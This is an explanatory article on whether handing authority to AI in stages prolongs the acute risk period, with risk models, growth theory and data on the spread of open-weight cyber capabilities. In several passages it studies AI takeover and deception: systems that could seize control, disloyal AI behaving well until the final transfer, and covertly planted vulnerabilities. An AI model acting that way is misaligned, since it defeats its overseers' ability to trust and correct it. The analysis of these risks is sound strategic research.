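# The Argument That Gradual Handoff to AI Prolongs the Acute Risk Period

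## Handing authority to AI and the acute risk period

A handoff happens when people give AI systems a position of trust, decision-making power, or both. Some plans for surviving advanced AI end with a handoff large enough for trusted AI systems to stabilize the world, which means stopping anyone from causing a catastrophe with AI. People could make that transfer once and deliberately (a one-time handoff), or in several steps, each conditional on how the last one went (a staged handoff). According to the argument that gradual handoff prolongs the acute risk period, a staged handoff is more dangerous, though it looks more cautious, because while authority passes gradually, dangerous capabilities keep spreading, people keep misusing them, developers keep racing, and more AI systems hold some power but not enough to end the danger. Nobody has set out the whole argument in one place, and its parts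 come from different authors, most of whom were writing about something narrower.

### Two kinds of handoff

In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2026) distinguishes trust handoffs from decision handoffs. In a trust handoff, people put AI systems in a position to do them serious harm and rely on the systems not to. In a decision handoff, the systems make the choices, either outright or subject to approval by a human who approves nearly everything.

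His small examples come from programming. A programmer has Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, write most of a codebase. Anthropic's own security tests indicate that the model could have planted vulnerabilities without the programmer noticing, but it probably didn't, so the programmer makes a small trust handoff and carries on. Later the programmer makes a small decision handoff by no longer choosing file structures or thinking about the back end, and instead stating a goal and accepting every suggestion that doesn't look absurd at a glance.

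The large examples come from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. In the scenario's September 2027, thousands of copies of a system named Agent-4 run in the datacenters of an invented company, OpenBrain. Agent-4 is better than any human at programming and hacking, has helped build the security around itself, and advises the company's leaders. They have now given it the job of designing its successor and aligning it, which means making it pursue what its makers intend. If Agent-4 is disloyal, the company has already lost, and quite possibly so has everyone else. The large decision handoff comes in July 2028, in the gentler of the scenario's endings. A system named Safer-4 is required to obey a human Oversight Committee, and it does. It also negotiates and carries out a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart. The committee doesn't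 object, because every time it objected before, it was persuaded that it was wrong. Kokotajlo compares this to a child king with a trusted vizier, where the king's word is still law but someone trying to predict whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier.

When unqualified, the terms refer to the large versions. "Trust handoff" is the point after which AI systems could seize control if they chose to, and "decision handoff" is the point after which they make the important decisions in practice. The two can happen at different times.

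One reader of Kokotajlo's draft found both handoff terms vague. The reader pointed out that a company's employees could wreck it if they acted together, but nobody would say the shareholders had handed off trust to them. The reader preferred to ask how much oversight there is and how far power has concentrated in one system. Kokotajlo, who had already described both kinds of handoff as matters of degree, said he was somewhat dissatisfied with his terms and asked for better ones. This vagueness complicates the comparison between gradual and sudden handoff, because if nobody can tell when trust handoff has happened, a plan described by its designers as a single transfer may in practice be gradual.

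Handoffs also vary in scale, scope and reversibility. The authority handed over may belong to one person, a team, a company, a government or humanity as a whole. It may also be partial, as when a company lets AI systems set research priorities while its managers keep control of deployment and relations with governments. Reversibility is how easily people could take the authority back. A handoff can be staged along any of these dimensions, but reversibility matters most to the case for staging, because people cannot act on what they learn from a step they cannot undo.

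Kokotajlo gives two reasons why people might hand over so much authority. The world might be in an arms race so close to war that relying on AI systems looks like the better option. Or two rival states might want an agreement that neither trusts the other's humans to keep, and might trust suitably trained AI systems to keep it. An essay from the research organization Forethought goes much further, arguing that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI because AI systems are likely to be more virtuous than humans and better at making decisions. The essay argues for systems whose values change as they reflect on moral arguments.

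Others want to hand over much less authority. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny describe AI systems that would deal with the risks from powerful AI while humans keep control of long-run questions, such as how to govern the Earth. The idea of dealing with the acute danger before the large questions of value is older than their essay.

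### Where the acute risk period comes from

The phrase "acute risk period" comes from a strategy statement in a fundraising post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. MIRI (2017) started with the outcome it wanted and worked backwards, asking at each step what would most likely bring that about. The resulting chain has five steps.

A project first builds a "minimal aligned AGI". AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, and "minimal" means that the system has only the capabilities needed to end the danger. MIRI expected alignment to be very hard and every extra capability to make it harder. (It later clarified that the phrase does not mean "minimally aligned".) The project then uses the system to automate a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks, producing technology that can reduce the risk.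 People use that technology to end the acute risk period. In the stable period that follows, they can improve their judgment and solve the full alignment problem for autonomous systems. They make the long-run choices about what the future should contain only after that.

The order matters because MIRI expected irreversible decisions about the long-term future to go catastrophically wrong if people made them under time pressure. The danger from AI creates that pressure, so people have to end the danger before they make those decisions.

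MIRI gave no formal definition of the acute risk period. Here it means the time during which someone could cause an existential catastrophe with advanced AI and nothing reliably prevents it. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Ten years without a catastrophe would not end the period if only luck had prevented one. The period ends when some actor can reliably prevent others from causing an AI catastrophe. This stabilizing actor might be a government, a coalition, a company or an AI system. People in this debate also use the term "pivotal act" for an action, usually imagined as done with AI, that removes the danger from other AI projects.

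MIRI attached demanding conditions to the first link. The project would need tight security, trustworthy command, a detailed understanding of how the parts of its system divide up the work, and enough lead time to work on safety before a rival caught up. In 2017 MIRI believed no existing project met all these conditions.

The plan centers on a limited AI system. MIRI called it "task-directed", a term that *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in the online alignment reference work Arbital, connects with goals that are bounded in space and time and that a bounded effort can satisfy. A system with such goals does not need unlimited powers, so its builders can try to limit them. Nothing in the chain puts an AI in permanent charge of the world. In Kokotajlo's terms, the plan probably involves very little decision handoff but a large trust handoff, since a system able to end the acute risk period could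 presumably also do a great deal of damage. Anyone who cites MIRI in favor of giving AI broad and lasting authority needs a separate reason for it and an answer to MIRI's warning about locking in flawed decisions in haste.

### State risk and step risk

MIRI's chain explains why ending the period matters. The claim that the period's length matters rests on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks in *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. A step risk, or transition risk, arises once, when people make a particular change.

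A family in a house with bad wiring faces a state risk, meaning some chance of fire every month until they replace the wiring. Replacing it brings a step risk, since the electrician may make a serious mistake. If the family waits, they may find a better electrician, but they also spend more months at risk of a fire. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies the same reasoning to the creation of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Delay gives researchers more time to work on alignment, which could make the step safer, but the cumulative risk of nuclear war or an asteroid strike grows in the meantime, and other dangerous technologies may arrive.

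A state risk is measured by its hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Total risk grows with both the hazard rate and the length of exposure. For a step risk, as the reference entry *State vs. step risk* explains, the total risk of the transition does not generally depend on how long the transition takes, so there is no presumption for or against prolonging it.

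A handoff is a transition, and if its danger were purely a step risk, spreading it over ten years would not increase the danger. The argument therefore also needs to claim that the world stays in a dangerous state throughout a long handoff, like a family living in a house while rewiring it one room a year. The argument could fail if each stage of the handoff makes the world safer, as each finished room might make the house safer. The risk would then fall as the handoff went on, and a slow handoff might not be so bad.

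For a project that is handing over authority, much of the state risk comes from outside the project. Greenblatt and Stastny list AI systems at other companies becoming misaligned, foreign adversaries, terrorist misuse, an AI-driven collapse in people's ability to work out what is true, and background dangers unrelated to AI. They expect such risks to keep arising, but allow that the first outside threat of catastrophic size might come well after the first handoff. So the hazard rate need not be constant, and a short staged handoff might fall largely within a period of low outside risk.

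### The five premises

Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. During the acute risk period, the danger of an existential catastrophe accumulates with time.
2. Handing over authority in stages takes longer than handing it over once.
3. AI systems that hold only part of the authority cannot remove the danger.
4. Many partly empowered AI systems add dangers of their own.
5. A single transfer of enough authority would end the acute risk period.

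The conclusion is that a staged handoff carries more total risk than a one-time handoff, unless staging has benefits that offset the added risk.

The argument depends on some of its premises more than others. Someone could reject the fourth and still accept the conclusion, because longer exposure to the old dangers would be enough to support it. The third is harder to do without. If partial authority lets AI systems catch most terrorists or restrain most reckless developers, then the hazard rate drops with each stage, and much of the supposed disadvantage of staging disappears. The comparison also fails without the fifth, because people would take the whole step risk of a large transfer and still be in the acute risk period afterwards.

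The second premise, that a staged handoff takes longer than a single transfer, holds only if both plans begin from about the same level of confidence in the AI systems. Part of the appeal of staging is that people can begin with less confidence. A government that refuses to make a single large transfer until it is nearly certain of its AI systems may wait longer than another government needs to complete all its stages.

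A staged handoff lets people learn, which weighs heavily against the five premises. If an AI system proves untrustworthy or incompetent while it controls little, the damage stays small and people can stop the handoff. With a one-time handoff, people rely entirely on a judgment they make beforehand. Greenblatt and Stastny themselves describe forms of partial deference, in which people trust AI systems fully on some tasks and keep doing or checking others. For instance, humans might keep making the strategic choices until a later generation of AI systems could take those over too.

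### The closest direct statement

Greenblatt also co-wrote, with Thomas Larsen, the alignment roadmap that comes closest to stating the conclusion directly. The roadmap supplements *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario of how governments and companies should handle AI. According to another writer's 2026 summary of the roadmap, there may be no clear handoff point in practice, and responsibilities may shift gradually, but this would probably be riskier than "a relatively crisp, intentional, and well-planned handoff".

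The statement concerns an AI company, which Greenblatt and Larsen assume is a responsible developer with a lead of one to twelve months over its rivals and leaders willing to make sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. At the handoff point, the company puts its AI systems in charge of AI development: building and aligning their successors, dealing with exogenous risks, and setting strategy. The handoff does not extend to world government. The acute risk period continues after the handoff because the AI systems must still outpace the company's competitors or stall them. Greenblatt and Larsen called the roadmap a very rough draft, and they thought an AI takeover was arguably the most likely result of following it, given how little time and how few resources it assumes.

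The gradual shift described in the roadmap is mostly drift. The roadmap predicts that companies will push capabilities past the important thresholds without ever deciding to hand off, until humans are too slow to follow what is happening and AI systems are running things by default. It recommends instead measuring the thresholds, watching for when they are crossed, and then deliberately empowering AI systems if that beats the alternatives. A staged handoff, in which each step waits on the results of the last, differs from drift and could be just as deliberate as a single transfer. The roadmap therefore gives good reason to plan a handoff, but less reason to make it all at once.

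Greenblatt and Stastny come closer to the worry that gradual handoff prolongs the risk. They fear that developers will delay handoff while continuing to build more capable systems, because handing over authority sounds scarier than making AI more powerful. But they would welcome a slowdown in capabilities that gave people more time to prepare. In their view, a slow handoff is dangerous mainly when the rest of AI development does not slow down too.

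## How risk adds up over a staged handoff

A staged handoff exposes the world to the step risk of the transfers themselves and to the state risk that accumulates until the last transfer is complete. A short formula combines the two:

survival = (1 − q) × exp(−H)

The total step risk, q, is the chance that at least one of the transfers causes an existential catastrophe, so 1 − q is the chance that none does. H is the hazard rate summed over the time the handoff takes. A hazard rate of 5% a year for six years gives H = 0.30. The chance of surviving the whole period is exp(−H), here 74%. Simple subtraction would give 70%, which overstates the danger, because a catastrophe can happen in the fourth year only if none happened in the first three. The two chances multiply because humanity has to survive both the transfers and the period over which they take place.

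The count stops when the handoff is complete, so anyone who compares plans this way assumes the argument's fifth premise, that AI systems with enough authority would end the acute risk period.

### Three versions of the same six years

Suppose, for illustration, that a government could make a one-time handoff today with a step risk of 30%. There is no waiting period, so H is zero and the chance of survival is 70%. The government could instead hand over the same authority in three stages of two years each. Whether that is better depends on the hazard rate during each stage.

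| Case | Hazard rate per year in the three stages | H | Chance of surviving the wait | Staging wins if its total step risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5%, 5%, 5% | 0.30 | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| B | 5%, 2.5%, 1% | 0.17 | 84.4% | 17% |
| C | 5%, 7%, 7% | 0.38 | 68.4% | no level |

In case A, partly empowered AI systems do nothing about the danger until the last transfer. The wait alone lowers the chance of survival to 74.1%, so each of the three transfers can carry a risk of just under 2% before the overall chance falls below 70%. The staged transfers would have to be more than five times as safe as the single transfer, which is a large improvement to expect from caution.

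In case B each stage makes the world safer, perhaps because AI systems with only some authority already stop most attempts at misuse. Each transfer could then carry a risk of up to about 6% before staging became the riskier option. In case C the danger grows during the handoff, as it might if dangerous capabilities spread or developers race. Staging is then riskier even if every transfer is perfectly safe.

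All three handoffs take six years, so duration cannot explain the difference in their exposure. If case B took twelve years, with four in each stage, H would be 0.34, still lower than in case C. The argument that gradual handoff prolongs the acute risk period therefore depends on how the hazard rate changes between stages, not only on how long the handoff takes.

How much a faster handoff lowers H depends on which stage is shortened. In case B, cutting a year from the first stage lowers H by 0.05, while cutting a year from the last lowers it by only 0.01. In case C, cutting a year from either later stage lowers H more than cutting a year from the first. Someone who expects partial authority to work should therefore finish the first stage quickly and can take longer over the last.

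The example also favors the one-time handoff by assuming it happens immediately. If the government needed two years to prepare, at the same 5% hazard rate, and the step risk stayed at 30%, the chance of survival would fall to 63%. Staging would then be safer in case A with a total step risk of up to 14.5%, and even in case C with up to 7.4%. But preparation would presumably make the one-time handoff safer, which would lower those limits.

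### When in the process the delay falls

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models in more detail how unevenly danger might be distributed over time, though for AI development rather than handoff. In the model, a laboratory divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research while its AI advances from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost every intellectual task. Gan counts state hazard for each month that an AI of a given capability is in use, and step hazard for each unit of capability gained. Slowing down therefore adds state hazard but leaves total step hazard unchanged.

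In Gan's scenario, the advance takes 18 months at full speed. The hazard rate starts at about 0.5% a month. By the end, it is high enough that a month at that rate would carry about a 70% chance of catastrophe. Three quarters of the accumulated danger falls in the last three months. Gan assumed this pattern to match the view that danger rises steeply with capability. Under that assumption, the timing of a delay matters a great deal.

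Suppose safety research achieves nothing, so extra time brings no protection. In Gan's scenario, a twelve-month pause at the start still lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. The weak early model adds little danger during the pause, and because computing power keeps growing, the laboratory later passes through the most dangerous levels faster. The same pause raises the risk if it begins after about month 13. Holding capability research to a small share of computing power throughout shortens the laboratory's lead by a year, as the early pause does, but raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 points. The benefit of the early pause depends on the assumption that moving faster doesn't make each step more dangerous.

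For a handoff, this suggests that waiting adds the least risk while AI systems are still weak. A project that starts small transfers early might spend most of the handoff in a fairly safe period, while one that starts the same stages after dangerous systems are widespread would be closer to case C.

### When faster progress is safer

The best-developed case for speed comes from economic growth theory. In a model of technology in general, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin by assuming that the hazard rate depends only on the world's level of technology. A given level may include both a widespread ability to engineer viruses and a good ability to detect them. Total risk is the area under the curve of the hazard rate over time, and they rewrite that area as a sum over technology levels:

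X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

Here X is total risk, δ(A) is the hazard rate at technology level A, and Ȧ is the speed of progress at that level. Dividing by the speed gives the time the world spends at each level. Doubling the speed halves that time and therefore halves the risk from that level.

Faster progress may raise the hazard rate for a while, because dangerous technology arrives sooner, and still lower the total risk. This is possible only if the world is heading toward safety. If the hazard rate never falls far enough, a catastrophe is certain in the long run, and a temporary speedup only changes when it happens. Stopping progress wouldn't prevent a catastrophe either, since a constant hazard rate, however small, eventually brings one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate might have been much lower then, but humanity would have to go through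 the nuclear standoffs again.

In the simulation, the hazard rate today is 0.1% a year and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small because the hazard rate is low, and the same leap would matter far more if the rate were 5% a year.

In their own counterexample, technology makes the world more dangerous, while protective policies and tools improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology advances. Technology can then advance faster than protection, and in this example acceleration reduces the chance of long-term survival from something positive to zero.

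Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up consumption to buy safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the planner spends more on protection. The hazard rate rises and then falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve economists have drawn for pollution. In their main model, survival is possible only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer. Faster growth then helps by shortening the dangerous phase and bringing forward the time when people will pay to end it.

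### Adding the danger of the transition itself

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider danger from developing a technology, as well as from having it, which is closer to the step risk of a handoff. In their model, the hazard rate, or danger per year, is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). When ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the danger per year and halves the number of years, so the total danger stays the same. When ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the danger per year, so the total doubles. When ζ is below 1, going faster lowers the total. The exponent represents whether running two dangerous experiments at once is more or less dangerous than running them one after the other.

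A good policy response can make speed safer even when ζ is somewhat above 1, because greater danger prompts more precautions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their equation exaggerates this effect because it treats a single precaution as protecting against every experiment under way. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works roughly like that, but safety equipment has to be bought separately for each laboratory. They conclude that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous.

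In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage from that version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, faster growth increases transition risk if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, and there may be a limit to how fast it is safe to grow. But the safest rate stays above zero as long as any state risk exists.

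### What carries over to a handoff

The choice between one transfer and several depends on something much like the exponent ζ. If splitting a large transfer into three leaves the total step risk at 30%, which is like ζ = 1, staging only adds the risk of the wait, and a one-time handoff is safer. If a large transfer is much more dangerous than the small ones combined, as when ζ is above 1, staging reduces the step risk but lengthens the exposure. To make up for the longer exposure, it would have to reduce step risk by nearly 25 percentage points in case A and by 13 in case B. Much of the disagreement about staging could be described as a disagreement about whether reductions that large are plausible.

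The counterexample also applies here. If methods for checking AI systems improve at a pace that doesn't depend on the handoff, a hurried handoff may happen before the methods that would have made it safe exist.

The growth models give much less support to the claim that people should hand over authority quickly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner study the speed of technology as a whole, and a government can delay handing over authority without slowing technology. AI elsewhere would keep improving, so the later stages would happen in a more advanced and perhaps more dangerous world. In slides for a talk on the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say their argument has no bearing on how strictly to regulate the deployment of AI at a given level of development, or on whether to slow particular kinds of AI. Giving authority to an existing AI system looks much more like deployment than like general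 technological progress.

A single planner who weighs consumption against safety is also a poor stand-in for several governments and companies that fear one another. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on an early draft by Aschenbrenner objected that fear of being conquered can drive spending on dangerous technology no matter how rich people become. The 2024 paper concedes that bad policy could reduce or even reverse its result.

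The risk also depends on what AI systems do with the authority they receive. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models growth in a world run by transformative AI that does nothing to reduce existential risk. In that world, faster growth raises the extinction hazard. Speed helped in the earlier models because it brought a safer condition sooner, but this model has no safer condition to reach.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) illustrates the trade-off between state risk and step risk with a heart patient, who can live with a slowly growing daily risk of death or accept a large risk all at once in surgery. Bostrom models the launch of superintelligence as a single event but acknowledges that the real process may be gradual, and expects the same considerations to apply. The tension between waiting and acting does carry over, but a model with one launch date cannot represent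 whether a first operation leaves the patient healthier or weaker for the second, which is the difference between cases B and C. Bostrom's calculation also counts ordinary deaths from aging and disease among the harms of waiting, so its results don't translate directly into a chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

### How far to trust the numbers

No one has observed an existential catastrophe from AI, so every hazard rate in this debate is a guess. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, assumes a 75% chance of AI takeover over an 18-month advance at full speed, but only "for the sake of example". Gan builds on that figure, calls the scenario's magnitudes "judgments, not estimates", and reruns the scenario with total risks of 25%, 10% and 5%.

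These differences are large enough to decide the question. A one-time step risk of 30% is equivalent to an accumulated hazard of 0.36. If the 75% were spread evenly over the 18 months, a staged handoff would match the risk of the single step in less than five months, even if every transfer were perfectly safe. With a 25% total it would take about 22 months, and with a 5% total about ten years. These figures probably overstate the danger of waiting, since some of the takeover risk comes from building stronger systems, and a project could avoid its own share by not building them.

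Uncertainty about the hazard rate slightly favors staging. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 9% a year. The average is 5%, as in case A, but the average chance of surviving six years is 76%, not 74%, because a 1% rate raises survival more than a 9% rate lowers it. The limit on step risk therefore rises from 5.5% to about 8%. The general rule, which *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* applies to delayed rewards, is to weight the result at each possible rate by that rate's probability. However, staging could tolerate a total step risk of nearly 26% if the rate is 1%, but would be the worse choice even with no step risk if the rate is 9%.

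A single figure for total step risk also does not show how the transfers depend on one another. Three independent transfers with a 10% risk each have a total risk of 27%. If the risk depends entirely on whether the AI systems are loyal, and disloyal ones would act at the first opportunity, the total is 10%, because systems that pass the first transfer will pass the others. Staging does worst if disloyal systems would behave well until the last and largest transfer. The early stages would then remove none of the 30% risk, and survival would be 59% in case B and 52% in case A, compared with 70% for the immediate handoff.

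The length of the handoff also depends on results, because each step begins only after people see how the last one went. If one stage in case A goes badly and people repeat it, two more years at 5% bring H to 0.40 and survival to 67%, before counting any step risk. A plan that looks slightly better than a single transfer could easily turn out worse, although repeating the stage may also have prevented a disastrous final transfer.

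Some step risk may recur in full at every stage. Over six years a project would probably replace its AI systems several times, and each new generation could have new faults. If every transfer carries a 5% risk, however little authority it involves, three transfers carry a total risk of 14%. Staging is still slightly better in case B, with 72% survival. A fourth transfer in the same six years would lower survival to 69%, so adding stages doesn't always make a handoff safer.

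Whether the risk returns in full depends on how much safety knowledge still applies to later systems. In Gan's scenario, pausing for a year at the start and moving capability researchers' computing power to safety work cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if all the knowledge still applies. If half of it is lost by the end of the advance, the probability falls only to about 31%.

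## The spread of dangerous capabilities and their misuse during the handoff

A handoff becomes case C, in which the danger rises from stage to stage, if dangerous capabilities spread faster than AI systems gain the authority to contain them. The spread usually begins when one company's newest system can do something dangerous, such as break into a corporate network without human help. For a while only the company and its customers can use that ability, and the company can watch for misuse and cut off anyone it catches. Within months its rivals have systems that can do the same. Then someone publishes an open-weight model with the same ability, and anyone can download its learned parameters, modify them and run the model on private machines. Nobody can recall those copies. Meanwhile, the AI systems in a staged handoff may still have authority only to give advice.

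### Many actors, each with a small chance

Suppose that n actors could each cause a catastrophe, and that each has a probability p of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each actor has a chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that all n actors get through the year without causing one is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, the chance that at least one actor causes a catastrophe that year is about 5% for 5 actors and about 39% for 50.

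Five such actors would produce roughly the danger in case A. With 5 in the first two-year stage, 15 in the second and 50 in the third, the chance of surviving the six years would be about 24%, compared with 74% in case A. By the last stage, p would have to fall from 1% to 0.1% to keep the danger at 5% a year, and to 0.02% to match the falling hazard rate of case B.

The formula assumes that the actors succeed or fail independently, which is probably not quite true. People using the same open-weight model may all run into the same technical obstacle. If that obstacle stops either everyone or no one, the total stays at 1% however many people try. At the opposite extreme, where no two actors succeed in the same year, 50 actors give a total of 50%. Shared tools and obstacles probably make the formula's answer somewhat too high.

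Actors also differ in how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. If 49 careful organizations each have a 0.1% chance of causing one, their combined chance is about 5%. Adding one reckless group with a 20% chance raises it to 24%. The risk therefore depends on how soon the capability reaches the few people who are malicious or careless enough to cause a catastrophe with it. So n shouldn't count everyone who downloads a model, since hardly any of them want to hurt anybody.

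Dangerous capabilities can spread even when everyone who has them means well. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg give an example in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. Most of them think it is too risky to publish the discovery, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. All the scientists may have meant well and judged honestly, but the most optimistic one decided for everybody. If publishing would do harm, and each of five people has an independent 10% chance of misjudging that, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them publishes. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position defer to the group, for instance by taking a vote.

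Publishing a model's weights fits this description well, because one developer can do it alone and can't undo it. A one-time handoff fits it well too. If several projects have AI systems strong enough to stabilize the world, the project most confident in its systems will probably hand over authority first, and that confidence may be mistaken. The curse is therefore an argument against a hasty single transfer as well as a slow staged one.

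The closest argument about malicious actors is in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom asks what would have happened if physics had allowed people to make nuclear weapons from everyday materials. Among billions of people, a few would have used them, and no government could have watched everyone. The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom counts the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation, which is well short of extinction, and doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true. If it is true of advanced AI, a staged handoff leaves the world vulnerable until AI systems have enough authority to provide the missing protection, which may not require full authority.

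### How long capabilities take to spread

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available proprietary model scored at least as high on an index that combines many benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first proprietary model to match its score. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had a lag of 177 days. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model.

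The research group Epoch AI averaged the lag over a longer period, from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the leading model at the time was not significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average, or six months earlier if the open model had to score strictly higher. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so there is little sign that the overall gap is closing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar figure, about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

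These averages probably understate the gap, because developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more heavily for well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar difference for V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model looked about two months behind the frontier on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but about eight months behind on a set that CAISI (2026) had committed to in advance, which included some private tests. Leading companies also withhold some of their strongest systems from release, so comparisons of public models leave those out.

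For misuse, how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in dangerous abilities matters more than how far they lag in general ability, and the best measurements concern hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. It warned that open models might not repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April, but by October they had nearly done so. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, rated the Chinese model GLM-5.3 the best open model. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, it scored 160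 on Epoch's hacking index, just below GPT-5.5 at 162 and Mythos Preview at 165. The best closed models had by then reached 171.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measures some of the capabilities that are spreading. The two institutes tested models on a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, reached step 11 on average. Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched in July, reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The simulation was easier than a real attack on a well-protected company, since nobody was defending the network and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if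 someone gave it initial access.

Price also affects how many people can use a capability. In AISI's tests, one long run against a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

Even a ten-month lag is short compared with a handoff that takes years. Before a two-year stage was half over, anyone could download a model roughly as capable as the best public systems were when the stage began. A three-month handoff might finish before those capabilities spread, but a six-year one could not. However, the lag starts when a capability appears, not when the handoff begins, so capabilities also spread while a government prepares for a single large transfer.

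Developers can deliberately slow the spread of dangerous capabilities. Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these precautions. The released model still did better than its predecessor. Such restraint is also subject to the unilateralist's curse, because it works only if every developer of a comparable open model does the same.

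### What misuse has looked like so far

Much of the public evidence of misuse comes from developers' own threat reports. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and to extort money from them. In November 2025, it described a spying campaign against about 30 targets by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the model sometimes made up findings. In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. Some of the Russian operators' claims spread far enough to draw official denials, but the Iranian operators' AI-written comments seem to have attracted little attention.

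These reports leave out misuse of open-weight models that people run on their own machines, because a company can observe misuse only on its own servers. As capabilities spread, misuse moves to places developers can't observe, so the number of reported cases could stay steady while the actual number grows.

Attackers don't always need AI of their own. In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in November. Binance's investigation, covered by the news site Futurism, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that this tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If Segal is right, the theft is weak evidence of what attackers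 gain when capabilities spread. It is better evidence that staged handoff creates a different danger, because every AI system with some authority gives attackers something else to hijack.

AI helped defenders first in the case of PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that in early August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a way to take over machines running PHP. A small group then kept the discovery secret for about ten weeks while preparing a fix that changed about 200 files. According to OpenAI, as reported in *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), AI found the problem before attackers did. But people had missed an earlier chance to fix it. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the small team that maintains PHP had known of the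 bug for two years.

The flaws did not stay entirely secret before the emergency patches. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that attempts to exploit them began on October 17, four days before the patches, and that mass activity followed soon after the patches came out. The leaks that Pearlman describes began on October 20, so they can't explain the first attempts. Government agencies, media organizations and others took sites offline, but Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, points out that these shutdowns were precautions and don't show that anyone had hacked the sites.

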